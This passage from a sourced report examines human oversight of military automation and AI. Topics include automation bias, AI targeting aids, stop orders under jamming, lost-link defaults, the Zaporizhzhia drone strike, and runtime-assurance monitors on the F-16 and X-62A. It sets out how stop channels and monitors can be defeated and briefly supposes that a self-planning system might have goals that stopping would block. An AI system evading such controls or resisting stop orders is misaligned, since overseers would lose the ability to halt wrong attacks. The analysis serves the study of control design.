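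Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have settled whether the aircraft was hostile, because an attacker could also have been at that height. The Pentagon was investigating its own ship without access to the airliner's flight recorder, so its judgement that nobody on the ship was culpable deserves some caution. The recordings are harder to dispute, especially because witnesses on the nearby frigate USS *Sides* also remembered the aircraft climbing.

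Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, though Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. By either estimate, he had far longer than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The air-defence officer could have checked the altitude at a glance. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at the data instead of listening to colleagues.

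The aircraft was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it, but some crew members later remembered seeing it at 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one of these memories to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the hit, when it was falling into the sea. An inquiry that had only the crew's memories might have wrongly concluded that the aircraft was diving before it was hit.

### Measuring automation bias

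The Patriot crews are a standard example of automation bias. Hawley separates it into two effects. Operators stop monitoring carefully, and when they have to decide, they follow the machine. The *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake, because its computer system had the aircraft's correct altitude but the crew believed each other instead.

Accidents cannot show how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the many occasions when a crew trusted the software and was right. Measuring its frequency requires an experiment with a comparison. Horowitz and Kahn designed one for national security decisions in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), noting that earlier studies had often focused on pilots and aviation or used narrow samples.

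The study compared each respondent's behaviour before and after receiving advice from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Descriptions of the adviser's testing and training gave respondents high or low confidence in it, and a control group received no advice. The human analyst is important because if people change their minds just as readily for an analyst as for an equally well-tested algorithm, they are deferring to advice in general, and better software labels would not fix that.

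Horowitz and Kahn wanted to compare countries without the influence of experts' prior training, so a survey like theirs is a weak guide to how a Patriot crew behaves. The crew's trust came from years of training, they had seconds to decide, and they thought they were about to die.

### Approving without deciding

Targeting aids raise a different problem, because they influence the decision before it reaches the supervisor. Suppose an aid scans a town and shows an officer the three of forty vehicles that best match an enemy missile launcher. One is beside a school. The officer checks the picture, agrees that it is a launcher and approves the strike. Another launcher is on an empty road, but the camera caught it at a bad angle, so it scored too low to appear. The officer might well have preferred that target but never learns about it.

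In this example the officer can catch a wrong suggestion but not one the software failed to make. The officer's job has also changed from choosing targets to looking for reasons to reject the software's choices. If the software also selects the pictures and intelligence shown with each suggestion, the officer has to check its choices using evidence it selected.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) repeat their complaint about late approval and add that when people supervise software that carries out tasks, they think less deeply about each task and come to see the machine's actions as normal. They also say that early uses of decision aids in intelligence and surveillance have narrowed the options people perceive, but they give no measurements of this effect.

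An officer writing in 2026 for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes what approving a strike can be like for a commander. At 02:47 a recommendation arrives from an ally's AI system with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer's advice. The strike goes well, but the commander later wonders what standard the decision was supposed to meet.

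Ninety seconds is 1/640 of sixteen hours, so the commander can check only a few points of the analysis. That may still be worthwhile. A general who approves a plan after a short briefing is in a similar position, but can usually question the people who wrote it.

The best-known dispute over such approvals concerns Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily on AI-derived target lists and that staff approved some recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israel Defense Forces called the figures baseless and described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence to help human analysts.

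The Cove argues that the disputed figures do not change the problem, whether the list had 37,000 names or 3,700 and whether the error rate was 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Even with the lower figures, 37 people would be on the list by mistake. An approval step protects them only if the person approving can recognise the error, and checking the same database again may not reveal it.

### People misidentify targets too

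A person without a machine may do no better. In August 2009 the American platoon leader Ray Ramos was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two American soldiers, one by a ricochet. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

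He still wants people to decide whenever soldiers fight at close range. He argues that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little clutter. In a city, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks pattern-matching software cannot make that judgement.

His argument about streets is plausible, but his own story does not support it well. He had judgement, experience and good soldiers, and he was wrong because several sources agreed on something false. A machine given the same reports might have made the same mistake. To show that human approval makes attacks safer, someone would have to compare the errors of people alone, machines alone and the two together on the same targets. Neither his case nor the *Vincennes* provides that comparison.

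People on well-equipped ships still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an unexpectedly early volley of Houthi drones and missiles had put the crew under extra stress, and some of the causes were systemic.

Human supervision is most likely to help when the supervisor has information that the machine lacks or has not used properly. The *Sides* is a small example. Its captain considered the airliner's path, the lack of fighter radar signals, earlier flights and what an F-14 could do to a ship, and judged the aircraft no threat. He was also under less pressure because the airliner was not heading toward his ship. A supervisor who sees only the machine's label has no such information to add.

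### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The display changes proposed after the *Vincennes* shootdown address errors that demonstrably occurred. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screen and make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigation did not test whether these changes would have prevented the shootdown, and the petty officer misreported a number already on his own screen.

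Better identification would help prevent wrong attacks before a supervisor has to intervene. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing on the Patriot incidents found electronic identification unreliable and urged crews to use procedural methods as well. The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair its transponder system and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Flying in a corridor is evidence that an aircraft is friendly even if its transponder fails, but an enemy who learns the route can use it too.

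Extra staff help with queues, but they do not automatically add independent judgement. In the crowded control room of the *Vincennes*, three other people supported the false report of a descent, but investigators could not establish that the three had reached that view independently. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced officer in the old post. Crist believed this had removed a check on the information.

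After the friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, the Army rewrote much of Patriot's software and tested a new coordination centre at battalion level, so that two people in a van would no longer have to conduct the engagement alone. Hawley reports that such incidents were still far too frequent during the test. Units had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and many of the old human errors returned.

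The test is discouraging evidence about new software and staffing without better training. It does not show that the coordination centre was a bad idea because, as Hawley points out, equipment is hard to judge when crews are poorly prepared. Nor was it a fair trial of the Defense Science Board's recommendation to train on confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had been briefed on.

For AI targeting aids, most remedies are still proposals. Annett and Giordano want compulsory human checkpoints where an operation might escalate, outputs people can understand, and logs others can audit. The Cove suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and that the commander acknowledge each aloud. It also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes, and a legal officer who asks whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.

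The legal officer's question is probably the most useful of these, because reading a score aloud does not make it more accurate, and a second approver who sees the same screen may just agree. But if an independent check added 45 seconds to each review in the earlier illustration, twenty drones would need three full-time supervisors instead of 1.5. A commander who adopted the check without adding staff would lengthen the queue and tempt supervisors to skip the check.

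Armed forces could measure whether any of this works by including false targets in exercises and counting how many attacks on them the supervisors stop. Fogarty made a similar proposal in 1988, that some of the drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners and send airliners' codes near simulated enemy aircraft. An equivalent test for a targeting aid would mix wrong recommendations that have high confidence scores with correct ones. Such exercises would need to run for hours at a realistic pace, because a crew that expects a trick in the next five minutes will be unusually alert.

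## What happens when the link fails or a stop order is sent?

A supervisor who notices a wrong attack still has to get an order to the machine. The supervisor may order it to break off that attack, return home, or disable its weapon. Suppose a drone is flying at 30 metres a second towards a truck 3 km away, and its operator sees on the video that the truck is full of children. The drone will reach the truck in 100 seconds.

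### From decision to confirmation

The operator also needs the radio link to decide whether to stop, because the video arrives over it. If the picture is two seconds old, the drone is 60 m closer to the truck than it appears. If an enemy jams the video, the operator never sees the children. False video could also hide the children, or cause a needless stop by showing children who are not there.

The ground station then has to authenticate the order by attaching proof that it comes from someone entitled to give it. In a common method, the station and the drone share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from the order and a serial number, and the drone repeats the calculation and compares the results. An enemy without the key cannot produce the right code, and the drone rejects a recording of an earlier order because its serial number has already been used. Jamming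 does not affect this step, because it happens inside the station. The step can cause a delay if the operator has to look up a code or get a colleague to agree, and the drone flies 600 m closer in twenty seconds. An enemy who has stolen the key can forge orders that the drone will accept.

Jamming does the most harm during transmission, because it fills the drone's receiver with noise. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a drone 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power receives the noise 100 times more strongly than the order. Links tend to fail close to the target, where the operator most needs them. The station can keep repeating the order, but each failed attempt takes time. Meanwhile, the enemy can transmit false orders.

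The drone's software checks the code when an order arrives. It discards forgeries, but also genuine orders that jamming has garbled, because the code no longer matches. If the software rejects old messages to guard against replayed recordings, it may also reject a genuine order that arrives late.

The drone then has to carry out the order. If it needs five seconds to turn away, an order that arrives in the last 150 m is too late. A forged order that has passed the check ends an attack the commander wanted. This step also assumes that the machine has no goal of its own that stopping would block, which is less certain for systems that plan for themselves.

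Finally, the drone reports that it has stopped. If the report is jammed or delayed, the operator cannot tell whether the drone missed the order or obeyed it, and has to assume that the weapon is still live. A forged report is worse, because the operator will stop trying to halt the drone. A link can also fail in one direction only. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes a Predator drone that lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground, on a mission in May 2009. The drone did not come back to base, and nobody found a crash site.

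### What the drone does when it hears nothing

A drone is in the lost link state when it can no longer exchange messages with its operator. At 30 m/s, it can travel 18 km in ten minutes. If the operator does not know how it will behave, it could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 1,000 square kilometres. Crews therefore program a default behaviour for lost link before launch.

The American Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, has an unusually clear procedure for a lost link. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of instructions for flights in airspace set aside for the Shadow, says the aircraft waits 15 seconds, flies straight to a chosen point and circles there. If the link has not returned after an hour, the aircraft cuts its engine and opens a parachute. Commercial drones let the customer choose. DeltaQuad's manual *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* lists holding, returning, landing, shutting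 down or ignoring the loss as options, and the factory setting is to return after 60 seconds. A Skydio drone continues an automated task until its timer runs out, then goes to a place the operator chose before the flight.

For an armed drone, each default has a different cost depending on why the link failed.

| Default | Cost if the loss is accidental | Cost if an enemy caused it |
|---|---|---|
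| Return | A brief fault ends the mission | The enemy drives the drone away without firing a shot, and may follow it to its base |
| Loiter | The drone burns fuel and occupies airspace, but can resume its mission | The drone circles where the enemy can shoot at it |
| Land | The drone may come down on a road, in water or out of reach | The enemy may capture it intact |
| Disarm | The drone cannot attack a legitimate target | One jammer disables every weapon within its range |
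| Continue the mission | The drone may carry out an attack that its operator would have stopped | Jamming does not prevent the attack, but the operator cannot prevent a wrong one either |

A commander can combine disarming with the other defaults, because those affect only the drone's flight. A drone that disarms and circles for ten minutes before going home can endanger people only by crashing. But it is useless for those ten minutes, even if the link failed because of a loose cable.

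The commander usually has to choose one default for both causes, because the drone detects much the same loss of signal whether a hill or a jammer is responsible. Strong noise on the channel suggests jamming, but it may come from friendly forces. The length of the wait is also a compromise, since a shorter wait means more brief dropouts interrupt the mission and a longer one lets the drone fly further without supervision. A drone at 30 m/s covers 450 m in the Shadow's 15-second wait and 1.8 km in DeltaQuad's 60-second wait.

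Other pilots and air traffic controllers also need to know what the drone will do. A page on George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* says makers and operators use different procedures, which makes the aircraft harder for controllers to predict. For a NASA study of how controllers cope, Fern and colleagues used an MQ-9 flight manual and interviews with pilots to simulate three lost-link procedures then in use. In two of them, the aircraft flew home along the route it had come by, which is convenient for a controller but in war also lets the enemy know where to wait for it.

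A default such as flying home can itself fail, because it requires a position, which jamming may also take away. On 13 September 2009 American controllers lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan, and it stayed on a course that would take it out of the country, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said commanders ordered an attack on the aircraft only after trying every way of regaining control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which relies on a New York Times account of leaked Pentagon documents, says an F-15E fighter destroyed the Reaper's engine with a missile. The controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the aircraft into a mountainside.

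Ukraine seems to have done something similar to a Bayraktar TB2 drone over Kyiv in May 2023. Drone Wars' *Drone Crash Database*, citing a press report, lists the drone as shot down after its operators lost control. Shooting down a drone doesn't depend on its radio or software working. But it requires a weapon in range and someone who knows where the drone is, so it suits one large aircraft much better than a hundred small ones.

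### Why jamming moved target selection on board

The armies fighting in Ukraine jam each other's drones, and if a drone is set to do anything but continue its mission when it loses the link, jamming can stop its attack. Developers first responded by automating the last part of the flight. The operator picks a target on the video, the software locks on to it, and the drone can finish the attack if the link fails. This helped Russian attack drones get past jamming while the operator kept the final decision, according to Censor.net's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*.

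Software can also replace satellite navigation. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Russia's V2U drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is probably a response to jamming.

Neither method helps if the link fails before the operator has found a target. If jamming begins 5 km out, a drone flying at 30 m/s needs nearly three minutes to arrive. Nobody can choose a target for it during that time, and a truck that was at a crossroads may have left. The drone can still attack the truck only if its software finds and selects it.

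Jamming does not make on-board selection necessary for every target, though. Outlook India points out that a drone can resist jamming and still leave the choice of target to a person. Its example is Ukraine's new interceptor drones. The defence ministry says an operator selects the incoming aircraft and orders the attack, and the interceptor then guides itself. A fuel depot does not move, so a planner can choose the exact tank before launch. The military case for on-board selection is strongest for targets that move or whose exact location is unknown.

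The CSIS study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to attack. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has since said that the country had been testing a fully autonomous drone system in occupied Crimea. He said the drones attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians.

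### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that software chose the drone's final target.

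According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), human operators directed the drone to a petrol station. On the final approach, its software appears to have selected an object there on its own, probably a propane tank, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone then failed to avoid the building in its way.

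The evidence that nobody was steering is fairly good. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the investigation, says that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six. None of them was transmitting, and an operator can't steer a drone by video unless it transmits.

It is harder to show that software picked the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna might be following a programmed route. The better evidence is the computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they found terrain pictures and code showing which kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack.

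Reporters photographed such modules in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it had made them. This does not establish what the computer did on 6 July. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and according to Outlook India, Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. The drone hit a wall, so the claim that it was aiming at a propane tank is an inference. Ukraine, which did the forensic work, is a party to the war. Autonomous target selection is the most likely explanation, but outsiders have not verified it.

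Some news reports described the strike with more certainty than the evidence supported. In Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, says that if the findings are confirmed, the strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. The Insider reports her view without the condition. 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, citing an Austrian newspaper, calls it the first documented case in the world.

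Even if the investigators are right in every detail, people chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and the software chose only which part of the station to hit. A stop order could have saved the victims only if the Russian operators had wanted to send one, and the drone had no antenna to receive it. Jamming control links also doesn't protect a city from a drone that has none. 24ur reports that residents now hang sloping plastic sheets over gas tanks to confuse the drones' cameras.

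### Two people and a coded lock

American nuclear planners also had to control weapons far from the people in charge of them, but they chose to keep a weapon unarmed if no authorization arrived. Under the two-person rule, no one can arm a nuclear weapon alone. A device called a permissive action link, or PAL, has helped enforce this rule since the early 1960s. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a PAL prevents arming until someone enters two different codes at nearly the same time, and the military usually changes the codes on a regular schedule.

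*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) calls the permissive action link (PAL) a cryptographic combination lock. The lock guards against enemy states, terrorists, and American troops who have gone rogue or are acting under pressure, but its original purpose was to keep control of weapons stationed with allies. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, also cites the fear that Warsaw Pact forces would overrun a base before its garrison could use or remove the weapons. It says senior generals resisted the locks partly because they took President Kennedy's order as a sign that he distrusted them.

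A code lock on a weapon works only if people keep the code secure. According to a well-known story, the launch code for American missiles was once eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the story confuses permissive action links (PALs) with other systems for controlling use. Still, the story illustrates a real temptation to set an easy code when an officer fears a missed launch more than an unauthorised one.

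Unlike cheap drones, nuclear weapons are few and guarded, and crews almost never need to unlock one. If 5,000 drones share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone can send orders to all of them. If each drone has its own key and the army changes the keys monthly, someone has to load 60,000 keys a year without mistakes, often near the front. Enemies also capture drones routinely, because many fall in enemy territory and some do not explode. The readable computers found in Ukraine suggest that at least one maker left out basic protection.

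Under the two-person rule, if a hundred crews launch drones from a hundred positions, each crew needs a second person with authority to agree. That person could approve launches by radio from headquarters, but the enemy could jam the signal. An army could instead lock drones in crates of twenty and issue a code that opens one crate for one day. A thief with that code would get twenty drones rather than 5,000. This would be affordable, but it would control only who launches the drones. Like a PAL, it could not recall them after launch.

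### The stop channel as a target

Recalling a weapon in flight requires a channel that reaches it, and if a commander can use that channel to stop a thousand drones with one message, so can an enemy who has the key. If the drones stop whenever they lose the link, an enemy can stop them without the key by cutting it. The always/never dilemma therefore also applies to stop orders. Checks strict enough to keep out false orders may also block a real one, and looser checks let false orders through with the real ones.

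The usual answer is that stopping should be easier than firing, because a false stop normally wastes an attack, while a false order to fire may kill people nobody meant to harm. For example, one person may stop an attack but two must authorise it, and doubt is treated as a reason to stop. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor also has operator overrides.

The harm done by each kind of mistake determines how much easier stopping should be. Suppose a wrong attack does nine times as much harm as stopping a right one, and let *p* be the probability that the attack is wrong. Stopping is better when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the commander should stop if the chance of error is above 10 per cent. For a ship's defensive gun the ratio may be reversed, which would raise the threshold to 90 per cent.

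False stops are also dangerous when an enemy can cause them at will. Infantry who attack relying on armed drones for cover may die if the drones suddenly return to base. After that has happened twice, their commander will be tempted to switch off the stop function, the sort of workaround Feaver describes.

A better version of the rule lets more people stop an attack without making stop orders easier to forge. A drone can check a code in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to exempt stop orders from authentication. Finding someone with the authority to send one takes longer. An army could therefore let the operator, the platoon leader or the legal officer each stop an attack alone, with a key already loaded in the equipment.

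The army could also make the easiest stop order temporary. Any of those people could order a drone to hold fire for five minutes, but it would take two of them to order it to ditch. An enemy who stole one key could then stop a drone for only five minutes at a time, and drones that received several holds in a row could switch to another key or go home. The drone in the opening example would turn away from the truck and circle for five minutes, flying up to 9 km, while its operator worked out whether the children were real.

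## Can a separate safety system enforce the limits?

A second program on board can enforce some limits by checking each action before the machine carries it out. Unlike a stop order, this doesn't require a working link or a supervisor who has noticed the mistake. In this approach, which engineers call runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over when a complex controller is about to break a safety limit, whether that controller is an AI system, ordinary software or a human pilot.

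A separate safety system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how he passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. The student could not respond, but the jet's collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

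### Propose, predict, switch

The software repeats a short cycle many times a second.

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as flying on at full speed.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would put the machine a moment later.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup, such as full braking, could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If it could, a switch passes the proposed action on unchanged. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

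Under the rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the machine receives the desired command if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and the backup command otherwise.

The safe set contains only states from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely, so it excludes some states that break no limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

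Under this definition, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there as long as the model predicts its motion correctly and the sensors measure its state correctly. The monitor passes an action only after checking that the next state is safe. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup takes over and keeps the machine in the safe set. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

The proof does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its actions, so engineers can install a new AI pilot without redoing the proof. They need a shortcut like this because testing alone cannot show that a controller is safe enough. Civil aviation rules treat a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours, and a thousand aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than a century to log that many hours.

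The approach grew out of the Simplex architecture, which was designed to let factories and armed forces change software while it was running (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). The standard protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority. But if a minority of the computers got an upgrade, the old copies outvoted them, and if a majority got an upgrade with a bug, the whole system failed. Simplex instead kept a trusted controller ready to take over from the new one.

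Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps balancing it. They invited audiences to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

The design also requires that the new software cannot bypass the monitor. When a Simplex subsystem has a safety unit, all its communication with the rest of the system goes through that unit. If a drone's mission software had its own connection to the bomb release, a monitor on the flight controls could not stop it from dropping a bomb.

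### Stopping at a boundary

Suppose an uncrewed helicopter flies at 40 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area. It can brake at 4 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 40 × 0.5 + 40² ÷ (2 × 4) = 20 + 200 = 220 m.

The monitor must therefore act as soon as the distance left falls to 220 m. The helicopter then covers 20 m before the brakes take effect and stops ten seconds later, at the boundary. At 80 m/s it would need 840 m, nearly four times as much, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

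The answer is reliable only if the numbers used to calculate it are accurate. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3 m/s², the helicopter needs 287 m to stop and ends up 67 m outside the boundary. An error in the position estimate can have a larger effect. The table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong by 300 m.

| Position estimate | Estimated distance left when the monitor acts | True distance left | Where the helicopter stops |
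|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 220 m | 220 m | At the boundary |
| 300 m too far inside the area | 220 m | None: it is already 80 m outside | 300 m outside |
| 300 m too close to the boundary | 220 m | 520 m | 300 m inside |

In the dangerous case, the helicopter crosses the boundary while the monitor's figures still show 300 m to go, even though the software has no fault. The helicopter flies on at full speed for another two seconds before the monitor acts.

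Engineers can add a margin by having the monitor act when the estimated distance to the edge is 520 m. The helicopter then stays inside even with the worst error of 300 m, but it can no longer use a strip 300 m wide along each edge. Those strips make up about 12 per cent of a square 10 km across and 84 per cent of a square 1 km across.

A margin also works only if engineers know how large the position error can get. They can measure the range of ordinary sensor errors, but an enemy who fakes satellite signals chooses how large the error is. The enemy could also make the helicopter appear to be at the boundary when it is in the middle of the area, and the monitor would halt a legitimate mission. A second source of position, such as a terrain-matching camera, would at least reveal a disagreement with the satellite position.

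Designers also have to decide what the machine does when its safety system may be faulty. The F-16's collision-avoidance system must not start a recovery if a subsystem that supports it has failed, because a faulty sensor might make it pull towards the ground. This is sensible when a pilot is on board to fly the aircraft. Under the same rule, an armed drone without a pilot would carry on unchecked, so its monitor should probably disarm the weapon instead, and the commander would have to accept missing some attacks.

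Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with separate monitors that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so an aircraft might cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. If a drone will fly near a neutral country's border, someone has to decide before launch whether it should crash rather than cross the border.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

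The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved the student. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in autumn 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. When that path, with a buffer, meets the ground on a stored terrain map, the system flies the manoeuvre.

The Air Force had good reason to want an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Edwards Air Force Base counts 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which F-16s flew into the ground under control, with 24 deaths. By November 2023 Auto GCAS had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such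 deaths, but the laboratory helped develop it. The individual rescues are stronger evidence, especially those in which the pilot was unconscious and could not have pulled up.

Preventing collisions was the third priority in the design requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do that, which would leave them with no protection.

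In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start to pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, to find out when an automatic recovery would feel like a nuisance. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery was acceptable if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A monitor on a weapon would need similar trials, because commanders would want it switched off if they saw it block good attacks.

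Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It supervises a trained human who almost always flies safely, and it has only one danger to prevent.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that either a person or an AI system can fly. It has carried out live air-to-air engagements under AI control, and its latest AI flights supported a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Runtime assurance is one of several protections in this kind of testing. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examined the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network, a program that learns from examples, would fly the X-62A or a Learjet in formation with another aircraft. A runtime assurance monitor would prevent collisions, and a human safety pilot would be ready to take control at any moment. The aircraft would stay within a reduced range of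 speeds and manoeuvres, and the team would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand.

In September 2024 a different team tested a monitor on the X-62A by having a human pilot try to defeat it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights. The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence (a boundary the aircraft must not cross) and a maximum of 4 g.

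Their system blends commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>.

Here *h* measures the safety margin the aircraft would have left if the backup took over now, and β is a number the engineers choose. When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has nearly full control. When β*h* falls to 0.7, the pilot and the backup each contribute about half. At the edge of the safe set, *h* is 0, λ is 1, and the backup has full control.

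The backup maneuver is a level turn, since a jet cannot stop in the air. The turn's radius is *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *V* is the jet's speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 km, so a jet heading straight for a geofence must start turning at least that far away.

The X-62A stayed between its altitude limits and inside the geofence, even when the pilot banked hard towards the boundary. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model. It also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but chose to leave more control with the pilot.

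These are good results against someone who was trying to break the limits, although 14 test points are few and Singletary heads a company that is commercialising the technology. A human pilot was at the controls throughout. The proof applies equally to an AI pilot, but the aircraft's behaviour differed slightly from its model, and an AI system might produce sequences of commands that increase the difference. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural-network controller in a simulation of the X-62A.

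Sensors would also face harder conditions in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The flights therefore provide little evidence of how well a geofence would work under satellite jamming.

### Keeping flight software apart from mission software

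The US Air Force is applying a related idea to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. The standard software design for these jets separates flight-critical systems from the software that plans and carries out the mission. According to Army Recognition, this separation lets companies supply mission software without altering certified flight controls.

In February 2026, mission software from Collins Aerospace controlled General Atomics' YFQ-42A for more than four hours and carried out commands from a ground operator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* adds that separate flight software handled the automatic take-offs and landings.

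On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The fault was therefore in the flight system, which is supposed to be reliable whatever the mission software does.

General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) that the company's standard autopilot has 9.3 million flight hours. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could handle sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft, and it had made only about 43 flights. The new autopilot's protective limits have to change with speed, which Alexander said "gets really complicated".

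Runtime assurance works because the monitor and backup are simple enough to verify, but a new fighter autopilot is complex. In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich says that the response to the crash supports accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. He has a point, since the fault appeared over a desert with nobody on board, but fixing it does not show how many other faults remain.

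The limits Alexander describes also protect the aircraft itself. They can reject a turn that would overstress the wings, but cannot detect a turn towards the wrong target.

### What a monitor cannot measure

Every limit in these examples is a number that an instrument can supply. Orders to armed machines also contain limits of another sort.

| Limit | What the monitor needs | Can it check without relying on the targeting software? |
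|---|---|---|
| Stay above a minimum altitude | Altimeter and terrain map | Yes |
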